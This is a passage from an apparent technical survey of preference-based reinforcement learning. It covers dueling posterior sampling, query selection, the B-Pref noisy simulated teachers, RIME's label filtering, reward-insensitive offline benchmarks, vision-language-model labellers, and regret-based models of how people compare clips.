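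Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve it without scoring questions at all. The algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the reward for each action in each state. Every round has four steps:

1. Draw a complete guess at the dynamics and rewards from the two distributions, and compute the best policy for that guess.
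2. Do the same again with a second, independent guess.
3. Run both policies and ask the expert which run was better.
4. Update the dynamics with both runs and the rewards with the answer.

While the learner is unsure, its two guesses differ, so the expert compares runs that reflect different ideas of good behaviour. As the learner becomes more certain, the guesses converge and both runs approach the best policy. The learner never shows a run just to gather information, because each run is optimal under a guess that is still possible.

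For credit assignment, the algorithm counts how often each run took each action in each state. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are these counts for the two runs, it fits the rewards $r$ to

$$y = r^\top (x_2 - x_1) + \text{noise},$$

where $y$ is ½ if the expert preferred the second run and −½ otherwise. If one run spent 15 steps carrying the glass upright and 5 carrying it tilted, and the other spent 18 and 2, the answer is evidence about the value of three more upright steps and three fewer tilted ones. It says nothing about any mistake that both runs made equally often. This makes the theory harder than for ordinary rewards, because the learner pays for everything in both runs but learns only from the difference between them.

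The algorithm's performance measure is the cumulative regret,

$$\sum_i \big[ (V^* - V_{i1}) + (V^* - V_{i2}) \big],$$

where $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy and $V_{i1}$ and $V_{i2}$ are those of the two policies in round $i$. If the best policy earns 10 and the two policies earn 7 and 9, the round adds 4 to the regret. Counting both runs makes sense when experiments are costly, as in a clinical trial.

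The guarantee is the square-root bound given in the section on the surveys (Abdelkareem and colleagues date it to 2020). On average over the problems that the learner initially considers possible, the regret per round shrinks towards zero. This rests on several assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every run has the same length.
- The expert's utility is a sum of rewards for single steps, with a known limit on their size.
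- The probability of preferring a run rises in a straight line with its lead in utility. A lead of 0.1 gives 60%, a lead of 0.2 gives 70%, and no lead may exceed 0.5.

The last assumption is a strong one because it replaces the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line. A straight line can't describe an expert who is almost certain of their preferences across gaps of many different sizes, such as the gap between a small spill and a large one and the gap between a small spill and a broken laptop.

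### How much data is enough

Xu and colleagues' bound of 2020 gives a sufficient number of comparisons, but it grows with the number of states. Several later papers allow infinitely many states and require the reward to have a simple structure instead, such as a weighted sum of known features. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, drop that requirement. They first consider a learner that sees only one total reward at the end of each run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a number of runs on the order of

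$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best return. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $d$ measures the complexity of the functions that the learner fits, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ is low if a single spread of experience covers whatever any policy might do. It is at most the number of state-action pairs, but it can be small even for a robot with infinitely many states, if all its policies lead through similar ones. Chen and colleagues then prove an equally efficient result for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

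With a coverability of 10, a complexity of 50, runs of 20 steps and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the formula gives 400 million runs, so, like the earlier bounds, it is no use for planning a study with people.

Two other results in the same paper are more instructive. The first is about learners that fit a reward model to the answers and then use it to explore optimistically. In the worst case, such a learner never succeeds, because a wrong reward model can keep it in a region where it sees nothing that would correct the error. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward and the long-run values together. Most deep methods fit the reward first and still work on the benchmarks, so the worst case is evidently not typical, but it is a reason to keep some exploration that does not depend on the reward model.

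In the second result, Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task with known dynamics in which a learner that sees only each run's total reward needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. If the learner sees the reward at each step, the number of runs grows only with the square of the number of parameters. Comparisons of whole runs reveal even less than totals, so for some tasks no way of choosing comparisons can make learning efficient.

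UBP2, the planning method by Nabail and colleagues from June 2026, extends double exploration to neural networks. It favours comparisons between segments that have a high predicted reward and about which the reward model is uncertain, following the same optimistic principle as the planning score described in the last section. It ranks candidate pairs from its whole store of experience, whereas earlier methods usually took the best of a small random batch. It measures uncertainty about rewards with the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which, like information gain, separates uncertainty caused by limited data from noise.

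Nabail and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes that the dynamics and rewards are smooth and that the Gaussian processes used to model them give accurate uncertainty estimates. The system they tested instead uses ensembles of neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate. The theorem therefore supports planning optimistically but does not directly cover the experiments.

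### When choosing beats asking at random

Computing information gain requires samples from the learner's beliefs about the weights. Sampling is easy with a handful of features, but a neural reward model has thousands of parameters or more. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) proposes a way to get the samples that takes little computation. Its reward networks have two layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has about 5,400 parameters, and a table of how the uncertainties in each pair of parameters are related would have 29 million entries.

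PreferenceEKF first trains the network briefly on eight comparisons, saving 200 snapshots of the parameters. It uses these to find 200 directions in which the parameters mainly moved, then varies the network only in those directions, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the beliefs after each answer without reprocessing earlier answers. The learner can then draw 100 plausible networks and compute the information gain of every pair.

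Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 sets of recorded behaviour, including simulated walking, twirling a pen with a robot hand and finding a way through mazes. A simulated teacher answered 60 questions about segments of 50 steps and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. The score reflects how quickly the reward model learned to predict answers to new questions. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty, each with chosen and with random questions:

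| Representation of uncertainty | Lead of chosen over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace (a bell curve around the best parameters) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer only | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions clearly helped three of the methods. PreferenceEKF gained so little from it that chance could explain the difference, and Zhou and Biyik accordingly conclude that its chosen questions do no better than random ones. With chosen questions, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, so even with random questions it should beat an ensemble that chooses by about 0.04. In these tests, learning more from each answer helped more than choosing the questions. Part of PreferenceEKF's lead over the other methods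 was there before the first question, perhaps because they overfitted the eight initial comparisons. PreferenceEKF also took only 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling.

Among the acquisition functions, information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Choosing comparisons by disagreement or entropy did not help the two best learners, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling.

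Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that the benefit of choosing comparisons depends largely on how many random pairs are uninformative. If only one random pair in ten is informative, a method that always picks an informative pair needs a tenth as many questions as random selection, but if eight in ten are, it saves at most a fifth of them. Wilson and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Choosing helped greatly for the car in the valley, where most policies behave alike, while random questions were enough for the two-link robot. Recorded data from policies of mixed skill, like some of Zhou and Biyik's, probably contain many informative pairs.

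The other condition is that the learner's uncertainty estimates are good enough to identify the useful pairs. That is realistic for a weighted sum of a few sensible features, as in the driving study. It is much less certain for a neural network after a few dozen answers, and the dropout result shows that choosing pairs by poor estimates can work no better than choosing them at random. Random questions are therefore a strong baseline for neural reward models, and an experiment that omits them can't show that its acquisition function is worth the computation.

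A better reward model also need not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards learned from chosen questions, all five methods produced similar policies, which performed as well as those trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Their simulated teacher answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, which the learner also used to judge which questions would be informative. When crowd workers answered instead, none of the five methods predicted new answers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers' preferences.

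## Comparing methods with simulated teachers and recorded data

As of 2017, papers had rarely run the same test, so nobody could say which method was best. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a shared benchmark to make comparison possible. An earlier benchmark, DERAIL (2020), had focused on simple diagnostic tasks, whereas B-Pref uses simulated robots. A program answers B-Pref's queries, because collecting human labels would be slow and nobody knows a real person's true reward. This simulated teacher bases its answers on a hidden reward, which the researchers also use to score the trained policy. The main deep-learning papers before B-Pref had tested their methods with simulated teachers that never made mistakes.

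### A teacher with adjustable faults

Given two segments of $H$ steps, the teacher goes through four steps:

1. If both segments earn less than some threshold, skip the query.
2. If their totals differ by less than a second threshold, call a tie, which the learner records as (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise, pick the first segment with probability $P$, given below.
4. Reverse the choice with probability $\epsilon$.

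$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Big(-\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t - \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\Big]\Big)}$$

Here $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the hidden rewards at step $t$ of each segment. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher answers at random, and with a very large $\beta$ it always picks the segment with the higher sum. If $\gamma$ is below 1, later steps count for more than earlier ones. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, which gave six teachers:

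| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\beta$ very large | Always picks the segment with the higher total |
| Random noise | $\beta = 1$ | Right 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 98% when they differ by 4 |
| Mistakes | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the choice |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps have 65% of the weight |
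| Skipping | first threshold above 0 | Skips pairs in which both segments earn under a tenth of the current policy's average |
| Ties | second threshold above 0 | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a tenth of that average |

The random-noise teacher is hard to compare across tasks because its reliability depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, a reward gap of 1 would become a gap of 10, and the teacher would almost never err. The mistake teacher doesn't have this problem, and most later work on noise uses it.

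The benchmark has four tasks. In two, a simulated body learns to walk, on two legs (Walker) or four (Quadruped). In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. The walking score is the policy's return divided by the return of a policy trained on the true reward, and the arm score is the success rate. Each result is the average of the middle half of ten runs, so one lucky or failed run has little effect.

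### What wrong answers cost

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE, the off-policy method described earlier, with an on-policy version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both learned fairly well when every label was correct but often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers. On Quadruped, teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect teacher.

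Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, give figures for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. A perfect Walker policy would score about 1,000.

| Teacher | Walker, return | Button Press, success |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 100% |
| Ties | 931 | 100% |
| Skipping | 904 | 100% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 99.8% |
| 10% mistakes | 749 | 93% |
| 30% mistakes | 431 | 22% |

On these two tasks, 10% wrong labels reduce PEBBLE's performance moderately, although later papers often cite B-Pref as evidence that they ruin it. Performance collapses between 10% and 30%, even though PEBBLE had twice as many labels at 30%. A label carries at most 0.53 bits of information when 10% are wrong and at most 0.12 bits when 30% are wrong, so PEBBLE would need more than four times as many labels to compensate.

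Lee and colleagues also tried a standard remedy called *label smoothing*, which replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05. It barely helped, and Cheng and colleagues found the same. They present it as Christiano and colleagues' technique, but Christiano and colleagues softened the model's prediction, which limits the loss from any one answer. Label smoothing sets no such limit, so a wrong click on a pair whose utilities differ by 10 still adds 9.5 to the loss, compared with about 10 without smoothing.

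Simulated teachers work well for measuring how a specified kind of error affects a learner, because researchers know exactly which answers are wrong. They can't show which errors people make. They also answer every question with equal ease. In B-Pref, choosing uncertain pairs on Quadruped produced more ties than choosing at random, but also better policies. A person might have needed longer for those pairs, or guessed. Because every B-Pref teacher judges a segment by its rewards, the benchmark can't test the learner's assumption that teachers do so.

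### Filtering out wrong labels

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so a label that the reward model finds very unlikely is suspect. Suppose the loss on trusted labels is never more than $\rho$. The model then gives each true answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, or roughly $\rho$, for the opposite answer. If someone flips such a label, its loss is therefore at least about $-\ln\rho$. RIME ignores labels whose loss is above

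$$-\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + k_t\, s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses and $k_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The last term makes the filter more lenient early on, when the policy keeps producing behaviour that the reward model hasn't learned to judge. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $s = 0.5$, RIME first ignores labels to which the model gives a probability below about 2%, and later those below about 6%. If the probability is below 0.1%, it reverses the label and uses it.

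RIME's filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, so RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus during the initial exploration phase it takes from PEBBLE. This also smooths the switch to learning from the teacher's answers. In PEBBLE, a reward model fitted to a few noisy answers can undo much of what the policy learned while exploring.

With 30% mistakes, the parts worked much better together than separately:

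| Version | Walker, return | Button Press, success |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| With the trained starting model only | 483 | 26% |
| With filtering and reversing only | 457 | 65% |
| Full RIME | 741 | 80% |

A simpler method that drops a growing share of the highest-loss labels reached 572 and 74%. Filtering also doesn't remove the need for more labels. With 500 labels on Walker, RIME's return fell from 909 at 10% mistakes to 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the return at 30% mistakes to 741.

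Cheng and colleagues then asked five students with no background in robotics to teach the one-legged Hopper a backflip. With 100 answers, RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly beat PEBBLE. The researchers counted nearly 40% of the students' answers as errors because those answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward. That reward came from Christiano and colleagues' paper, where it had produced a less elegant backflip than human comparisons did, so some of the students' answers may have reflected good judgment.

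Many of the disagreements were probably about pairs of clips of similar quality, where a wrong answer does little harm. If each answer instead had a 40% chance of being wrong regardless of the clips, 100 answers would carry about 3 bits in total, as much as three answers from someone who never errs. That seems far too little to teach a backflip.

### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips being compared. One errs more often when the two clips are similar. Another's error rate depends on how much the forces in the robot's joints differ between the clips, because violent movement can make behaviour hard to judge. A third gives the wrong answer for the pairs whose clips the reward model scores most nearly equal. Others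 combine two of these patterns. The table shows RIME's average return over five runs, with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Nearly equal predicted scores | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips and nearly equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

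Results often varied by 100 points or more between runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The drop on Cheetah from 473 to 182 is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the new kinds of error hurt RIME more than random errors did in 83% of the comparisons on the three bodies.

Errors on nearly equal pairs are hard to catch with RIME's threshold. If the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, either label has a loss of 0.69. That is well below the threshold of more than 2 in the example above, so the filter accepts a wrong label and the model learns from it.

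Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, which they take as evidence that explicit filtering generalises poorly. But four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did somewhat better than chance on Walker and Quadruped and much worse on Cheetah. SURF was often the worst, probably because it trains on its own reward model's predictions and so amplifies any errors. RUNE tended to be the most stable.

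RIME also did less well in Li and colleagues' tests than in Cheng and colleagues' original ones, although Li and colleagues modelled their setup on the original. With 30% random mistakes on Walker, it scored 363, compared with 741 originally. This gap is larger than most of those between kinds of error, which is a reason for caution about any single published score.

These teachers are better seen as stress tests than as models of people. People who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right about half the time, whereas the third teacher is always wrong on the pairs it targets. It also picks those pairs by looking at the learner's reward model, which no labeller can see. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often non-experts make such errors to future user studies. They also describe TREND, a 2025 method in which three reward models pick out reliable labels for one another.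 It tolerated up to 40% random label errors, but needed demonstrations as well as comparisons.

### Recorded data that make any reward look good

Many newer methods learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. This suits benchmarks because researchers can all start from the same recordings and even the same human judgements. These methods usually learn a reward from comparisons of recorded segments, use it to score every recorded step, and train a policy on the scored data.

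Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether the reward matters in these tests. They replaced every reward in D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, with either zero or the average reward of the whole data set, so the rewards contained no information about which behaviour is good. Then they trained policies as usual.

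| Recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-skill policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium-skill policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, early training runs | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the Hopper and HalfCheetah data, the uninformative rewards did about as well as the true one. The algorithm in the table imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage. If every reward is zero, every action has the same advantage, so the algorithm copies the data. This produces a decent policy for Hopper and HalfCheetah because the data came from one. In the mazes, the recorded agent travels between random places, so copying it doesn't lead to the goal.

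On Hopper, the constant reward even beat the true one, probably because a run ends when the robot falls. The robot earns more reward the longer it stays upright, so it learns not to fall.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that even training on the negative of the true reward can produce good policies on many data sets. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic about behaviour that the data don't cover, so the policy learns to stay close to the recorded behaviour. If that behaviour is mostly safe and competent, such a policy will be too. This is useful when the reward is uncertain, but it makes such data a poor test of reward learning.

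Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which recorded segments to ask about. On a scale where 100 matches the true reward, the five scored between 94 and 103 on the medium-skill HalfCheetah data, between 89 and 94 on the medium-skill Hopper data, and between 44 and 86 on the medium maze. A researcher who used only the HalfCheetah and Hopper data would conclude that how the segments are chosen hardly matters.

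The exact figures in the table need some caution, because the algorithm was clearly failing on some data sets for reasons other than the reward. Even with the true reward, it scored 468 on recordings of an expert HalfCheetah policy and 4,096 on those of a medium-skill one. But the survival-instinct result supports the same conclusion. The problem also affects the human-answer tests of Contrastive Preference Learning described in an earlier section. Hejna and colleagues used four data sets, and two of them were Hopper recordings of kinds that Shin and colleagues found insensitive to the reward. Differences between methods on those two may reflect how each method trains its policy more than how well it uses the answers.

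Shin and colleagues suggest testing methods on recordings of random behaviour or of many different tasks, and asking for behaviour that the recordings don't contain. For example, they used random movements of a cart and pole to teach a policy to spin the pole anticlockwise. The pole spun this way for an average of 72 steps out of 200 in the recordings, and for 190 under the trained policy. In a pilot study, six people taught an agent to circle a maze. No recording contained a complete circle, so simple imitation could not have produced this behaviour.

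### Learning from ten answers, or two thousand

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, ask only ten questions per task. Their method trains several reward models and a value function for each, which estimates long-run return. It then picks the pair of recorded segments with the largest

$$\big|\,\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\,\big|,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose they value one segment at 8 and 2, and another at 3 and 7. The score is $|6 - (-4)| = 10$, and the answer will show which value function is closer to the truth. If the second segment's values were 9 and 3, the score would be 0. The two functions would still disagree about how good the segments are, but both would prefer the second one, so asking would be less useful.

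OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor at steps where the value functions disagree most. This limits how far errors in the learned reward can spread to the values of earlier steps.

On ten robot-arm tasks with a simulated teacher, OPRIDE's scores average 67 (the paper gives the average as 65.3), compared with 57 for the next-best method and about 30 for Shin and colleagues' method. In a separate test on seven tasks, how the questions were chosen made a large difference. With the same discount rule, scores averaged 83 with OPRIDE's questions, 58 with random questions, and 57 with questions chosen by disagreement between models.

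Yang, Hu and colleagues repeated the check with uninformative rewards. On a task of pushing an object to a goal, OPRIDE scored 59 and a reward of zero everywhere scored 58. The next-best method scored 31, and Shin and colleagues' method scored 11. A reward learned from ten answers can evidently be worse than a zero reward, and OPRIDE leads on this task because it avoids that harm. The answers clearly help on other tasks, such as sweeping, where OPRIDE scored 79 and a zero reward scored 29.

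Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, start by learning from the recordings without any labels. A network turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers $B(s)$, and a second network learns to predict which states a policy will visit later. Together they give the system a whole family of policies, one for each *task vector* $z$. The comparisons only have to find the right $z$. If $\bar B(\sigma)$ is the average of $B$ over a segment $\sigma$, the segment's utility is

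$$U(\sigma) = z^\top \bar B(\sigma).$$

Suppose a careful carry of the glass has the average (0.8, 0.1) and a hasty one (0.2, 0.7). With $z = (1, 0)$, their utilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the careful carry a 65% chance of being preferred. Fitting $z$ means minimizing a convex loss over a few hundred numbers, which is much easier than training a new reward network. The full method, FB-PbRL, then also adjusts the networks.

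The experiments mainly used recordings of undirected exploration instead of D4RL, to avoid the survival-instinct problem. A simulated teacher compared 2,000 pairs for each of 16 tasks. The table shows the average return over the four tasks for each body.

| Body | Best earlier method | Fitting $z$ only | Full FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
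| Moving point | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Reducing the labels to 200 pairs lowered FB-PbRL's performance on Quadruped by only about 10%, and it still beat the other methods there when 20% of the labels were flipped. But it scored just 6 on moving the point to the bottom right, a region the recordings rarely cover, and more comparisons cannot make up for behaviour missing from the data.

FB-PbRL's lead was much smaller on three sets of recordings with human labels. It scored 70 against 76 for the best alternative on one pen-turning data set, 89 against 75 on another, and 71 against 70 on pressing a button. Both the recordings and the labels differ, so we can't tell which accounts for the change.

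Fixed sets of human labels are useful because every method learns from the same real answers. But they can't test a method that chooses its own questions, so Yang, Hsu and colleagues had to leave such methods out of this comparison. The labels also can't show whether people would approve of what the trained policy does, since nobody labels its new behaviour.

### A vision-language model as the expert

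Early attempts to get rewards from image models scored how closely an image matched a written description of the task. These scores were often noisy and inconsistent, according to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), which instead trains a policy directly on a vision-language model's comparisons.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used way of getting comparisons from a vision-language model. Given two images and the task's goal, the model first describes each image and compares how well they achieve the goal. A second prompt includes this analysis, and the model responds with a label. The system discards pairs labeled as showing no difference and trains an ordinary reward model on the rest.

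Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from 2025, on two simulated tasks:

| Model size (parameters) | Wrong labels, balancing a pole | Wrong labels, robot football |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46% | 46% |
| 32 billion | 7% | 36% |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | 30% |

The smallest model was barely better than chance at judging the pole, yet the policy trained on its judgments did far better than one trained with random errors at the same rate (a return of −201 compared with −2,237). Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, where errors do little harm. The larger models made fewer errors, but theirs did more harm than random ones. Those results come from single runs. In the football task, the goal sometimes hid the ball, and none of the models produced a successful policy.

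A model can also rank several images at once. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller to test whether this works better than comparing pairs. For rankings, it uses the *Plackett-Luce model*, which treats ranking as repeatedly choosing the best remaining image. If three images have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1) \approx 67\%$. The second then beats the third with probability 73%, so the full ranking has a probability of 49%. With two images, the Plackett-Luce model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. The paper also tests splitting each ranking into pairs.

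| Method | Model calls | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four images | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking five images | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Ranking five images, split into pairs | 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Comparing two images, one prompt | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Comparing two images, two prompts | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

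With five runs per method, no difference between the Plackett-Luce model and splitting rankings into pairs was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but five runs are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A ranking of four images contains six pairwise comparisons, so the ranking methods had about six times as many comparisons as the one-prompt method for the same number of calls. They still did not come close to the true reward on Door Close or Button Press, which suggests that the number of comparisons wasn't the main limit. Using a single ranking of three images per round reduced the calls to 182, but the success rate on Drawer Open fell to 49%, and one of the five runs failed completely.

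The researchers also had to adapt the tasks to the labeller by moving the camera, making the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view, and choosing tasks whose completion is easy to see. The models they tried struggled with grasping, and a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in a preliminary test. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of such systems, likewise concludes that large pretrained models offer many new ways to obtain rewards but don't eliminate reward hacking or errors in connecting a description to the scene.

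Labels generated by a model can show whether a machine can judge a task from images and a short description. They are less informative about learning from people, because the model's only information about the goal is what someone has already put into words. Someone who wants a glass carried "carefully" may not know what they mean by that until they see two runs on a screen, and the model has no access to that judgment.

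## What people judge when they compare two clips

Simulated teachers usually judge clips by the sum of the hidden rewards, and most learning methods assume that people do the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this assumption against an alternative by asking people to judge clips from a small delivery game.

### Partial return and segment regret

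The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model with a clip's *partial return*, $\sum_t r_t$, as its utility.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead tend to prefer the clip with less *segment regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big],$$

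where $V^*(s)$ is the best return that anyone could still earn from state $s$. The negative of this regret then serves as the utility in the Bradley-Terry model.

In the game, a van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It loses 1 for an ordinary move and 2 for a move onto brick, and a coin worth 1 can offset an ordinary move. If the van is four moves from its destination and the first is onto brick, the best possible return is −2 − 1 − 1 + 50 = 46. One clip shows the van driving onto the brick. The other shows it turning away to collect a coin, after which its best move is to drive back and lose 1.

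| Clip | Partial return | Best return still to come | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the brick, towards the destination | −2 | 48 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |
| Onto the coin, away from the destination | 0 | 45 | 46 − (0 + 45) = 1 |

People choose the brick clip 12% of the time if they judge by partial return and 73% of the time if they judge by regret.

When luck plays a part, this formula would penalise a good decision that happened to turn out badly. The general version, on which Contrastive Preference Learning builds, therefore adds up the advantages of the actions and reverses the sign:

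$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned the game by reading instructions and driving the van themselves, and the rewards were expressed in dollars. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Because everyone had learned the same reward, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They deliberately included many pairs for which the two accounts predict different preferences.

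Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly in a quiz about the rules and 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 gave 1,812 usable answers. The table shows how well each account predicted answers that the researchers had not used to fit it. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Account | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.693 |
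| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Segment regret | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicts the answers better, but neither account predicts them well. A model that assigned a 56% probability to every actual answer would also have a loss of about 0.57. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because each answer of "same" adds at least 0.69.

With the weight on partial return set to 1, the best-fitting weights in the last row of the table are 0.94 for the value of the end state and −0.53 for the value of the start state. Pure regret would have weights of 1 and −1, and pure partial return would have 0 for both. People therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the rewards within it, but they adjusted for where it began only about half as much as pure regret would.

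Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done. It didn't improve the fit, perhaps because they had already excluded the least attentive participants.

### Policies learned from the answers

The researchers next learned rewards from the human answers under each assumption and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 180 answers or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret assumption did so more often than the other.

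Partial return performed this well only with a second round of answers. With the first round alone, it produced policies worse than driving at random, while regret produced near-optimal ones. The researchers added the second round specifically to help partial return, choosing pairs to supply the missing information.

Regret also did better than partial return when a simulated teacher followed each account exactly. Learning from 300 comparisons produced near-optimal policies on 97 of 100 random maps with regret and on 86 with partial return. Regret describes people better, but these results suggest that answers based on it also contain more information about how to act.

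### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues call an account of preferences *identifiable* if the reward learned from unlimited answers about every possible pair always has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They prove that regret is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the expert's top-ranked segments reveal the optimal actions in every state.

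Partial return doesn't always reveal them. Suppose the van can take a safe road for a reward of 0 or a shortcut that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10.

| Prize | Best choice | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gamble | Win, safe road, loss | Win and loss tied, then safe road |
| 9 | Safe road | Win, safe road, loss | Safe road, then win and loss tied |

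An expert who judges by partial return and never errs gives the same answers for both prizes, so no number of comparisons can show the learner whether to gamble. If the expert errs in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, the learner can infer the size of the prize from how often the expert errs, but this depends on the errors following exactly that pattern.

As mentioned in the discussion of Contrastive Preference Learning, a learner can add a constant to every reward without affecting comparisons, and this causes another failure. If the constant turned the penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1, the van would collect the most reward by never arriving. In the first round of the delivery study, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the run ended, so the answers couldn't rule this out. The second round included pairs that ended at different times, and the researchers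 filled the remaining time with steps that had a reward of 0.

Single-step clips cause a third problem under partial return, because the expert's answers contain no information about the discount factor. The learner has to guess how much the expert cares about future rewards, even though the best policy often depends on it.

Identifiability as defined here concerns the best policies for the environment in which the expert compared the clips. It doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will work in a different environment, such as a van with different steering.

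### Clips that start in different situations

Regret accounts for how good the start and end of a clip are, but partial return doesn't, so partial return can't solve the problem of different starting states that Wirth and colleagues left open in 2017.

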